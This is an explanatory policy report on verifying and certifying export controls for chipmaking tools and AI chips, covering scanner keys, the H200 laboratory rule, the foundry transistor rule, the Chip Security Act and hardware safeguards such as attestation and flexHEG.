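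Under the US rule of December 2024, keys have the same export classification as the hardware or software they unlock, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. This includes keys that renew an existing licence. A seller therefore cannot ship a restricted feature locked and treat its activation code as uncontrolled. The rule also covers some equipment that improves overlay and some computational lithography software, which adjusts mask patterns to correct for distortions in printing.

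The American Enterprise Institute notes that the rule restricts software that could reconfigure DUV scanners for multi-patterning. It considers these measures useful but insufficient, because Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own tools for making 7-nanometre chips on older ASML equipment.

Withholding a key limits misuse but does not detect or stop it. It is most useful if the locked configuration cannot make the prohibited chips at a reasonable cost. Many scanners in China already can, and withholding the key to a better configuration does not restrain them.

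A toolmaker could go further and issue a key for a fixed number of exposures. Take the earlier example of a 28-nanometre line that needs 1.08 million passes a year, and add 5 percent for repeated exposures and test wafers. The key would allow 1.134 million passes. If the fab switched the whole scanner to 7-nanometre work, at 34 passes per wafer, it could still process:

1,134,000 / 34 ≈ 33,400 wafers a year

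Without the limit, a scanner making 1.5 million passes could process about 44,000 wafers. The key would cut the maximum diversion by roughly a quarter, which helps but falls far short of guaranteeing that the scanner makes only mature chips. To do better, the toolmaker would have to renew the key only after comparing the count with independent evidence of how many wafers the line processed.

### Servicing and spare parts

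Toolmakers can also apply pressure by withholding maintenance, and the Japanese machine-tool rules suggest a way to increase it. JMTBA's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) warns that a buyer who breaks an assurance may lose service on its other machines, even those it has used properly. METI may also refuse to let that buyer have new machines. Under a similar rule, a chipmaker with several fabs would risk far more than the output of one scanner.

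Engineers who visit to service a machine can detect misuse, and withholding service can limit it, because a machine without maintenance gradually becomes less accurate and breaks down more often. But the machine doesn't stop at once, and the owner may keep it running with spare parts in stock or parts from other machines.

The threat of withdrawing service also weakens if the toolmaker has already carried it out. The American Enterprise Institute proposes a ban on servicing any Chinese DUV scanner above a performance threshold, whoever runs it. The ban would close a gap in the Entity List by cutting off unlisted fabs too, but a fab that had complied fully would lose support just like one that had broken its promises.

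### Remote disabling

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could disable EUV scanners remotely if China invaded Taiwan. According to the report, ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this ability. A working remote switch would stop a machine outright, and faster than any of the software limits or service restrictions would.

However, because export controls have kept EUV scanners out of China, the reported switch addresses a different danger, that an invader would use the machines TSMC bought lawfully. The report does not establish that the DUV scanners in Chinese fabs have a similar switch. Even if they did, ASML would need evidence of misuse before using it, and the switch does not provide that evidence.

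A remote command also has to reach the machine. An owner who expects one could disconnect the scanner from outside networks, although this might cut off remote support. An expiring key avoids this problem because the machine stops unless a renewal arrives. In this way it is more like a relocation detector, which keeps a machine locked until the maker acts. The December 2024 rule covers renewal keys, so the US government could in principle require a licence each time a covered scanner needed a new key.

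A failed renewal, a diplomatic dispute or a stolen signing key could also halt lawful production. Mazak's US president acknowledged in 2007 that detectors might put some customers off. A fab with billions of dollars of equipment has more reason to worry than Mazak's customers, and a Chinese fab would have another reason to buy domestic tools.

### SEMI E187, a certificate that already exists

Chipmaking tools can already receive an independent certificate for cybersecurity. The industry responded with new standards after malware forced a major contract chipmaker to pause production in 2018, according to Amano in *SEMI Publishes First Cybersecurity Standards*. SEMI, the industry's trade association, published one of them, E187, in 2022. E187 has 12 core requirements, according to Padmanabhan in *New SEMI White Paper Offers Guidance on SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Standard Compliance*. They cover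 areas such as supported operating systems, network security, malware protection and security logs.

To check compliance, an assessor reads the design and user documents, tests whether the required protections work and examines the machine's logs, as Intertek's *What is SEMI E187?* describes. Two companies had received the first conformity certificates by November 2023, according to DIGITIMES's *SEMI releases cybersecurity reference architecture for semiconductor manufacturing environment*.

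Taiwan now has a formal scheme for certifying the cybersecurity of chipmaking equipment, set out in the Administration for Digital Industries and SEMI's *SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Specification for Fab Equipment Certification Scheme* (2026). A toolmaker or supplier sends its equipment to an accredited laboratory in Taiwan, then submits the test report to a separate certification body. Nobody who tested the equipment in the past year may take part in the certification decision. The certificate lasts three years. In that time, the certification body must carry out at least one follow-up check, which may include an on-site inspection.

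The rules on changes to certified equipment would suit export controls well. A certificate holder must report every modification. If a change significantly affects the security functions, the laboratory must test the equipment again, and a major redesign requires a new application. Applied to a scanner's installed options, these rules would prevent the machine from being upgraded without notice while keeping the certificate issued for its older configuration.

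E187 does not cover end use. It is meant to protect a fab from attackers, so the fab's owner normally wants the protections to work. In export control, the owner may be the one trying to defeat them. Fab security and export control can even conflict, because an engineer securing a fab would treat a foreign company's ability to shut down a scanner as a vulnerability.

The standard's scope may also be too narrow. According to PDF Solutions' *Introduction to SEMI E187*, the standard excludes programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers, and devices connected through sensor networks. A relocation sensor could fall into either category. The scheme also keeps test reports confidential. Its owners, including the Taiwanese government agency, receive only aggregated or non-confidential information unless the applicant agrees to share more. An export-control authority would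 need to know at least that a particular machine had failed.

### What a certifier would have to test

The certifier should assume that the owner has skilled engineers and years of unsupervised access to the machine. Testing the device only under normal operation would say little about whether it can withstand such an owner. The main tests might look like this:

| Question | Relocation sensor | Usage counter |
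|---|---|---|
| Does it register every relevant event? | Moves between floors, slow moves and moves with the power off | Production, test and repeated exposures, including those made offline |
| Does it survive a loss of power? | The machine stays locked if the backup supply runs out | The total stays intact after a shutdown or repair |
| Can the owner replace or bypass it? | The lock holds if someone removes the sensor or replaces the controller | A new circuit board or older software cannot reset the total |
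| Can someone forge the result? | Each unlock code works once, for one machine and one approved site | The counter signs each reading with a protected key |
| Does it disrupt honest owners? | Earthquakes and normal vibration rarely trigger the lock | A faulty reading leads to a check before any shutdown |

The Taiwanese hardware sensor keeps 30 days of data on acceleration, orientation and altitude, but a scanner could spend longer than that in a warehouse. The certifier would have to confirm that the machine stays locked if the record has a gap.

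False alarms matter more for a scanner than for a lathe. Some Japanese machine tools carry a plaque warning that excessive vibration alone can lock them. If a false alarm stopped a scanner that handles 275 wafers an hour, and the maker took a day to unlock it, the fab would lose up to 6,600 wafer passes. A less sensitive sensor would cause fewer stoppages but might not detect that someone had moved the scanner carefully.

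As with the wafer samples, ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes around 300 trials without a miss. Nobody will move a working scanner 300 times, so the laboratory would have to test the sensor on a smaller rig and then check a few complete installations. The result would apply only to ordinary moves, and one clever method of tampering could still defeat every unit of the same design.

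A usage counter can easily be precise enough. An error of 0.1 percent in 1.08 million passes is 1,080 passes. Replacing a 28-nanometre wafer with a 7-nanometre one adds 28 passes, so the error could hide only about 39 such replacements a year. The 5 percent allowance for repeated exposures and test wafers could hide about 1,900. The certifier would do better to examine that allowance and the counter's resistance to tampering than to pay for a more exact counter. It could also compare the total with the number of pulses the scanner's laser has fired, if the laser keeps a separate record.

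All of this requires help from the toolmaker. Japan already relies on makers in this way for used machine tools. Under METI's 2025 changes, an exporter other than the maker may use its own accuracy measurements to show that a machine needs no licence, but if the machine is less than 20 years old, the exporter must ask the maker to confirm the measurements and then notify the ministry. A scanner certifier would similarly depend on ASML for design documents, software and access to a test machine. But ASML is not an independent third party, so someone else would have to choose the tests and decide whether the scanner passed.

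## What do US rules require to be tested or attested about AI chips?

A company that wants to sell Nvidia's H200 AI processor to China needs a certificate from an independent laboratory, whereas suppliers of chipmaking tools vouch for their own customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set this requirement in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse such sales, but now considers them case by case if the chip falls under two performance limits and the exporter meets a list of conditions.

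### The performance limits and the volume cap

One limit applies to total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, which is below the limit of 21,000. The other limit is 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory. Bandwidth matters because a fast processor often has to wait for data when it runs a large AI model.

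| Chip | Approximate TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X, which BIS names as an example, only just falls within the limits. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence bill as the MATCH Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times.

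The rule also caps the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau at 50 percent of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If US customers have received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China and Macau. The count runs from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application, so a chip that has sold well in the United States for years has a large export allowance even if few Americans still buy it.

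### Who vouches for what

The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay US orders or take up factory capacity that US customers need, and that the chips are not for military use. For other conditions, the exporter depends on the Chinese buyer for information about how the buyer secures the building, how it screens its customers, and which companies in China and six other countries will use the chips remotely. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to anyone BIS has not been told about.

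The exporter or buyer supplies nearly all of this, so in conformity assessment terms it is a first-party declaration. BIS promises to check relevant parts "using any methods it deems appropriate". It expected about 100 extra applications a year and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes each.

Only the chip's performance needs a third party's confirmation. The laboratory must meet these criteria:

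- It has its headquarters in the United States, and no company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo controls it.
- It tests the chips in the United States.
- It has no financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, and gains nothing from the export except its fee.
- It has the expertise to confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips) and the capacity of the memory in its package.

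These criteria are stricter about ownership than about competence. The rule does not require accreditation, so no outside body has to assess the laboratory's methods before it starts work. The exporter chooses and pays the laboratory. In its explanation of the rule, BIS writes that laboratories must be free of any ties to manufacturers, but the binding text bars only financial stakes and other gains from the export. A laboratory that earns most of its income from testing Nvidia's other products might still qualify. However, BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another.

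A laboratory must test every shipment, but it may test a representative sample instead of every chip. The laboratory chooses the sample, so the exporter can't pick out chips that would pass. BIS sets no sample size. If 1 percent of a shipment consisted of more powerful chips in H200 packaging, a sample of 20 would have only an 18 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99²⁰). However, a smuggler would have little reason to substitute chips this way, because they could avoid the laboratory altogether.

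The certificate describes the chips on the day of the test, so it cannot show who later holds them or uses them over the internet. If an exporter had used removable software limits to bring a faster chip under the threshold, the certificate also would not show whether the chip's performance later changed. The H200 meets the threshold without such limits, but a future product designed for this rule might need them.

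### Have any chips gone through?

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Kessler's figure covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

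The Chinese government was also holding back sales, and had reportedly told companies that it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as for research institutions (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*). In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take limited deliveries. Each company's US-licensed allowance was up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. At the end of that month, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

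The rule does not name a laboratory. The exporter must give BIS the laboratory's name and address before shipping, but nobody has to publish them, so outsiders cannot easily judge the laboratory's independence. The system has also not yet had to handle hundreds of thousands of chips, because volumes have been small.

### A test or a toll?

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for Shanghai must be shipped to the United States for testing and then back across the Pacific. On the day the rule took effect, the United States introduced a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips. Flanagan and colleagues, lawyers at Covington & Burling, presume that the duty would apply to chips imported for testing. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that the US government would receive a 25 percent payment on H200 sales to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and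 an import duty avoids that problem.

This makes it plausible that the laboratory visit mainly serves to collect the tariff. BIS still presumes that it will refuse the same chips if they ship to China from anywhere other than the United States, even if a laboratory in Taiwan has tested them thoroughly. The H200's performance is also hardly in doubt, since Nvidia sells it openly in the United States. The detour does let BIS supervise the laboratory more easily and gives customs officers a chance to inspect the goods, but these benefits seem small compared with a tariff of a quarter of the chips' value.

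### The dies that reached Huawei

A performance test is useful only if the seller admits to exporting an AI chip. Huawei obtained advanced silicon through a company that concealed the real customer. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but TSMC stopped supplying it, and BIS added it to the Entity List in January 2025.

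Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made almost three million such dies, nearly twice the number Huawei aims to produce in 2026. A single deceptive customer may therefore have supplied more than a year of Huawei's planned output without any transfer of chipmaking tools.

TSMC had Sophgo's design files and made the dies itself, so it knew their size and manufacturing process, but not who would use them. Under the rules at the time, a foundry (a fab that makes chips that other companies design) could rely heavily on what its customer told it about a chip's performance and purpose.

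### The foundry rule

BIS reversed the burden of proof in its foundry due diligence rule of 16 January 2025. If a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, BIS now presumes that it is a restricted AI chip for data centres. The company can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

- The chip's designer is on a BIS list of approved companies, such as Nvidia, AMD and Apple, or has the lesser status of an authorised designer.
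- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product passes a transistor test.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved attests that the product passes the same test.

BIS chose to count transistors because a foundry can estimate their number without trusting the customer. The estimate for a finished chip is:

transistor count = sum over all dies of (transistors per mm² for the process × area of the die in mm²)

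A chip passes if its total transistor count is below 30 billion. The limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

Suppose a process can fit 100 million transistors into a square millimetre. A 120-square-millimetre phone processor would count as 12 billion transistors and pass, while a 600-square-millimetre AI processor would count as 60 billion and fail. The statement has to cover the finished package because two 200-square-millimetre dies would each pass alone, at 20 billion, but would fail if a packaging company joined them in one product. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, combines two large dies.

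The formula uses the density of the process rather than of the particular design, so a customer cannot reduce the count by leaving parts of a die sparsely filled. The method is crude because it also covers some large chips that have nothing to do with AI, and their makers need to use an approved or authorised designer or apply for a licence. But it is easy to audit, because anyone who obtains the finished chip can open it, measure the dies and compare the result with the attestation.

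A company that lies about its owners would have a better chance through the designer route. The original text automatically authorised any designer with headquarters in Taiwan or certain mostly allied countries, as long as neither it nor its parent was based in China or another embargoed country. From 13 April 2026, these designers also needed to have applied for approved status, and an application authorised them for 180 days. Foundries must send BIS information about authorised customers, which gives officials a chance to notice a suspicious newcomer. Sophgo would not have qualified because it is Chinese, but a shell company in Taipei with a hidden Chinese owner might have, and measuring its dies would not have revealed who owned it.

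In conformity assessment terms, the foundry's attestation is another first-party declaration. BIS's approval of packaging companies is closer to accreditation, since a government decides whose statement counts, but those companies still earn money from the chips they package.

The rule remained in place when the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would stop enforcing a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips. It is less clear how strictly BIS applies the rule. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* describes a House member's demand that the government enforce a Biden-era control meant to make chipmakers check their customers. That control appears to be this rule.

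### The Chip Security Act

The H200 test and the foundry rule apply before a chip reaches its buyer, and the Chip Security Act would add checks after delivery. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

The March version requires every covered chip that is exported to have a "chip security mechanism", which does not have to be part of the chip. It could be a regular inspection of the buyer's data centre, a company's statement that all its chips are accounted for, or a signal that shows roughly where the chip is. The Commerce Department decides which of these is enough.

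In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered an amendment, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, that kept much of this but gave the department more discretion. The table compares it with the two earlier versions, whose details come from *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring a mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year, after a report to Congress within 210 days |
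| Exporters report failed checks and tampering | Required, with rules due in 180 days | Required, with rules due in 1 year | Commerce may require it |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 2 years |
| Chips must then use stronger mechanisms | Yes | If Commerce decides so | If Commerce decides so |

According to Stan's summary, the December text gives the Commerce Department a year to require proof that smugglers have not diverted chips sold abroad, and lists audits and location checks as examples. It therefore keeps the March deadline and at least two of the March options. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic requirement could arrive as late as December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030 under the March timetable, which allows two years for an assessment and up to two more for a decision.

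Rehman, who is not a lawyer, also objected that the March text asks only for "periodic" inspections. A data centre that knows the date can borrow chips for the inspection or hide evidence of missing ones. The criticism is fair, but the wording doesn't prevent the department from requiring surprise visits when it writes the detailed rules.

The June amendment describes an acceptable company statement more precisely. A US company, its subsidiary or another firm that the department considers reliable must regularly confirm that it can account for every chip. A US company must also keep continuous control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. Covering repair and disposal makes sense because a smuggler could report a working chip as broken and sell it. But this arrangement lets a cloud company vouch for its own inventory.

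The amendment does not direct the department to require any physical change to a chip for location checks, a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside an approved area, or a kill switch. It covers only data-centre chips outside the United States. With 30 days' notice to Congress, the department could waive requirements that put US firms at an undue disadvantage against foreign rivals. It would also have to consider whether to relax export controls on chips with approved mechanisms. That could give buyers a reason to want the checks, which they rarely have under the rules on chipmaking tools.

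The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Support in Congress grew after lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in early December about whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China.

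BIS would probably not carry out most of the checks itself. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that under the March version of the bill BIS would need ten more employees to write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. Exporters would have to arrange the security mechanisms.

### Performance, origin and possession

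The three measures ask people to vouch for different facts about a chip, and each fact stays true for a different length of time.

| Measure | What someone certifies or attests | Who does so | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 rule | Performance: the chip is no more powerful than the exporter stated | Independent US laboratory | Before each shipment |
| Foundry rule | Origin: an acceptable designer ordered the chip, or it is too small to be a restricted AI processor | Foundry or packaging company, unless BIS recognises the designer | Before the chip leaves the manufacturer |
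| Chip Security Act | Continued lawful possession: nobody has diverted the chip | Exporter, data-centre operator, auditor or the chip itself | Repeatedly after the sale |

A chip's performance is the easiest thing to certify, because two competent laboratories should get the same numbers and the design rarely changes after manufacture. Its origin is harder to certify, since it depends on company ownership as well as the chip itself. Possession can change quickly, so a certificate of possession has little value unless someone renews it.

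A lawfully held chip can also be used unlawfully, for example if a banned Chinese company rents it over the internet while it stays in its approved rack in Malaysia. The June amendment directs the department to study ways of detecting both illegal access and diversion, but its basic requirement covers only diversion. The H200 rule addresses remote use through promises from the buyer, which the laboratory cannot test.

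None of the three measures gives BIS much information about chips that SMIC makes for Huawei. Those chips have no US exporter who would hire a laboratory, and SMIC has no reason to send BIS a transistor count. If Huawei can no longer get its dies from TSMC, its output depends more on the machines in Chinese fabs, which fall under the tool controls rather than these measures.

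## How would the security features of a chip be certified?

The Chip Security Act leaves the Commerce Department to decide which safeguards are good enough. In an earlier proposal, *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), Burga suggested that BIS grant a "High Security" certification to chips with built-in safeguards and let companies export more of them without a licence. Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wanted to give chip designers a commercial reason to develop these safeguards.

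### The High Security proposal

Burga fitted the proposal to worldwide chip controls that BIS had issued in January 2025. The controls included a licence exception for small orders, which let a company in most countries receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth $42.5 million. The exception had no limit per country, so a smuggler could get more chips by setting up more companies.

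Under the proposal, the yearly cap would fall to 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, in places with a higher risk of smuggling, such as Malaysia, Singapore and India. The old cap would still apply to certified chips. Burga argued that the plan carried little risk, because even if someone defeated the safeguards, the controls would be no weaker than before.

A smuggler who wanted 10,000 uncertified H100s would need 50 front companies instead of six. At a few thousand dollars each, 50 companies would cost very little compared with $250 million of chips, but BIS would be more likely to notice them.

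Burga wanted the safeguards to show whether a chip had moved to a restricted region or was serving a banned user or purpose, and to make it less useful if so. The proposal gives four examples:

- Location verification: trusted servers exchange signals with the chip and use the delay to work out how far away it could be.
- Metering: the chip records how much work it does, which can reveal a large training run without exposing the data.
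- Bandwidth limits: the chip exchanges data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, so a buyer cannot easily combine thousands of them to train a large model.
- Offline licensing: the chip needs a licence that runs out, after which it slows down or stops.

Under the draft rule, location checks could earn a certificate 60 days after publication, because advanced chips already have the necessary functions. Features that make a chip less useful for training AI would count after ten months. Both kinds of feature would have to resist tampering or reveal it, and defeating the safeguards on many chips would have to cost much more than defeating them on one. The draft joins the two kinds with "and/or", so a chip that reported its location but had no limits on its use could still qualify.

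One application would cover every chip of the same model. The designer would have to prove that the safeguards worked, for instance by hiring independent evaluators or paying outsiders to find flaws. BIS would decide whether to certify the model, with help from other agencies, and could revoke the certificate. Burga preferred broad goals to detailed specifications because much of the technology is immature. But two evaluators could easily disagree about whether a feature "significantly" reduces a chip's usefulness, so BIS would have to rely on its own judgement in each case.

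In May 2025 the Trump administration decided to drop the worldwide controls, which removed the cap that certification would have raised. But the basic bargain does not depend on that cap. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from CNAS, another US think tank, had suggested applying the bargain to ordinary licences. For countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, BIS would presume approval for chips with secure location checks and refusal for chips without them.

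Under the June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Department would consider easier exports for chips with security mechanisms, and could vary the required mechanism by region and by buyer. It would also have to estimate the cost of defeating each mechanism on a large scale. The amendment does not name a testing standard or require an independent laboratory.

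The proposal was to use certified safeguards in allied and neutral countries where smugglers might buy chips. Burga advised against using them to justify sales to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat them.

### What a certifier would examine

Most of these mechanisms depend on a secret key. The manufacturer puts a different key in each chip and registers a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signature. Attestation then works like this:

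1. A verifier sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip combines it with a fingerprint of its firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware, and signs the result with its secret key.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved firmware.

The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. Nvidia's H100 already has a key fused in at manufacture and can produce such reports, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). But if someone copied the key from the chip, another computer could answer in the chip's place. A certifier would therefore check how the factory creates and records keys and whether an owner could extract one.

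A chip that requires signed firmware starts only if the manufacturer has signed the code. Older versions also carry valid signatures, so an owner could reinstall one with a known flaw. To prevent this, a chip with rollback protection stores a minimum version number in protected memory. Once an update raises the minimum to 7, the chip will no longer run version 6. Nvidia's data-centre chips have both features, but CNAS doubts that they would withstand an attacker with physical access to the chip.

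An operating licence can run out after a set time or a set amount of work. Suppose an H200 receives a licence for 90 days of continuous use at 1,979 trillion operations a second:

1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.5 × 10²² operations

If smugglers took the chip just after a renewal, it would run for another 90 days, or 180 if the new owner used it half the time. A time-based licence would expire after 90 days however much the chip was used, but the chip would need a clock that its owner could not stop or reset. A certifier would also test whether the meter counts every operation and whether an owner can use the same licence twice. Ansari describes one version, from RAND, in which a chip without a valid licence runs at 1 percent of its normal performance.

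All of these features need physical protection. Tamper-evident packaging shows a lasting mark if someone opens it, but an inspector has to check it in person. A tamper-responsive chip detects the intrusion itself and erases its keys or stops working. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommended introducing these protections in stages. Firmware updates would add early operating licences, then designers would add tamper evidence for places that inspectors can visit and work towards full tamper-proofing in later generations. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough.

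Ansari rated how close each mechanism was to use in April 2026. "Near-term" means that it needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

| Mechanism | Rating | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks in software | Near-term | A copied key could let another computer answer |
| Tamper-resistant metering | Needs research and development | Existing counters on the H100 are meant for debugging |
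| Licences enforced by hardware | Needs research and development | New designs take years to replace older chips |
| Bandwidth limits built into chips | Speculative | Newer training methods need far less bandwidth |

The proposal's 60-day start for location checks is therefore plausible as an engineering target. Ten months looks much too short for the other features, unless BIS accepted early versions with weak protection.

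### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious design, flexHEG, which would let governments change the rules a chip enforces after it has left the factory. The AI chip, its memory and a small guarantee processor sit inside a sealed enclosure. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt it and sign claims about the chip's work. A developer could then prove that a training run stayed below an agreed number of operations without revealing the model or the exact total.

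The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as blocking the AI chip if the owner did not install a required firmware update every three months. If someone broke into the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

A small processor can check a sample of a large one's work, though it cannot repeat all of it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests giving the small processor about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which has 192 similar computing units, so that it could recheck the work of any one unit. A cheater would not know which unit the processor was checking.

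Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading AI chips. Older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the whole change would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. Replacing a part that data centres can already swap, such as the network card, would be quicker, but an attacker could disconnect that part more easily. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, but Ansari still placed it in the research stage in April 2026.

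The design helps certification because evaluators can examine a small, open processor far more thoroughly than a whole AI chip with secret circuits. The enclosure is harder to certify. According to Petrie and Aarne, only four devices on sale in April 2025 had the highest rating for physical security under the US standard FIPS 140. An enclosure for AI chips would need similar protection while letting out much more heat.

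### A security evaluation, step by step

Two established certification schemes could cover parts of a chip's safeguards, although neither was written for export controls. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, including the chips in passports and bank cards. FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and encrypts data.

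A Common Criteria evaluation starts with a security target, a document in which the designer defines the product, the threats it should resist and the conditions it relies on. If one of those conditions is that the chip sits in a guarded room with a trustworthy administrator, the evaluators do not have to consider an owner who takes the chip apart, and the certificate can be useless for export control. To prevent this, a government or industry group can write a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product. A profile for exported AI chips would need to list the owner as a possible attacker. FIPS 140-3 instead has a fixed list of requirements, and the designer publishes a security policy describing how the module meets them.

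Evaluators also need to know how capable an attacker to assume. Common Criteria rates an attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. Its vulnerability tests assume attackers ranging from basic to those with "high attack potential", the usual level for bank-card chips. The better-known evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, mainly describe how thorough the evaluation is. FIPS 140-3 has four levels. Level 2 requires tamper evidence, Level 3 adds a response when someone opens a cover, and Level 4 requires protection around the whole module.

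Researchers with physical access have broken some secure hardware, so the certifier must assume, as with chipmaking tools, that the owner is skilled and has plenty of time in private. An owner of AI chips may also have spare ones to ruin. Ansari distinguishes between companies avoiding a rule, well-funded groups outside government, and states with specialist laboratories. Even a state would struggle to open and alter thousands of chips one by one, so Ansari recommends aiming for tamper evidence against states and making cheating more expensive than compliance for everyone else.

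The cost of an attack has a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of chips:

total cost = cost of developing the attack + number of chips × cost per chip

A laboratory should report the cost of repeating an attack on each chip as well as the difficulty of finding the attack. Common Criteria evaluations of smart cards already score these separately. Suppose an attack costs $10 million to develop and $1,000 to carry out on each chip. Attacking 10,000 chips would cost $20 million, or $2,000 per chip, which is cheap for a processor worth $25,000. If each chip instead took $20,000 of laboratory work, the total would be $210 million, or $21,000 per chip, which would remove most of the incentive to smuggle.

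Next, the designer gives an accredited laboratory samples and design documents. The laboratory checks that the functions work as described and, under Common Criteria, tries to defeat them. At higher levels, its staff also inspect the sites where the company designs and makes the product. These inspections would be a good time to check how the factory handles secret keys. FIPS 140-3 testing is closer to a checklist. The laboratory runs the encryption functions on known inputs, examines the random number generator and carries out the physical tests for the claimed level.

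Under Common Criteria, a national certification body reviews the laboratory's report and decides whether to issue a certificate. For FIPS 140-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Canada's cybersecurity agency do this together. Both kinds of certificate normally last five years and apply to particular hardware and firmware versions. About 30 countries, not including China, recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates, though in most cases only for the less demanding evaluations.

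A firmware update changes the product that the laboratory tested. Under Common Criteria, the designer describes the change and its effects. The certification body can add a minor change to the existing certificate, but a major one needs a new evaluation. A FIPS 140-3 certificate does not cover an updated version until the authorities add it, though they have shorter procedures for small changes and for fixing published vulnerabilities.

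Mandatory updates make certification harder. A flexHEG device that needed new firmware every three months would go through 20 versions during a five-year certificate. If each review took four months, every version would be out of date before its review ended. A certifier could avoid this by examining the small, permanent part that checks signatures and prevents rollback, along with the company's process for producing updates. It could then allow urgent fixes immediately and review them afterwards. This would place more trust in whoever signs the firmware.

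### Can certification keep up with yearly chips?

As a rough guide, a Common Criteria evaluation takes six months to two years and costs from a few hundred thousand dollars to more than a million. FIPS 140-3 validation often takes one to two years, much of it spent waiting for government review, and costs from tens of thousands of dollars to several hundred thousand. An AI chip with new kinds of safeguards would probably fall at the upper end of these ranges.

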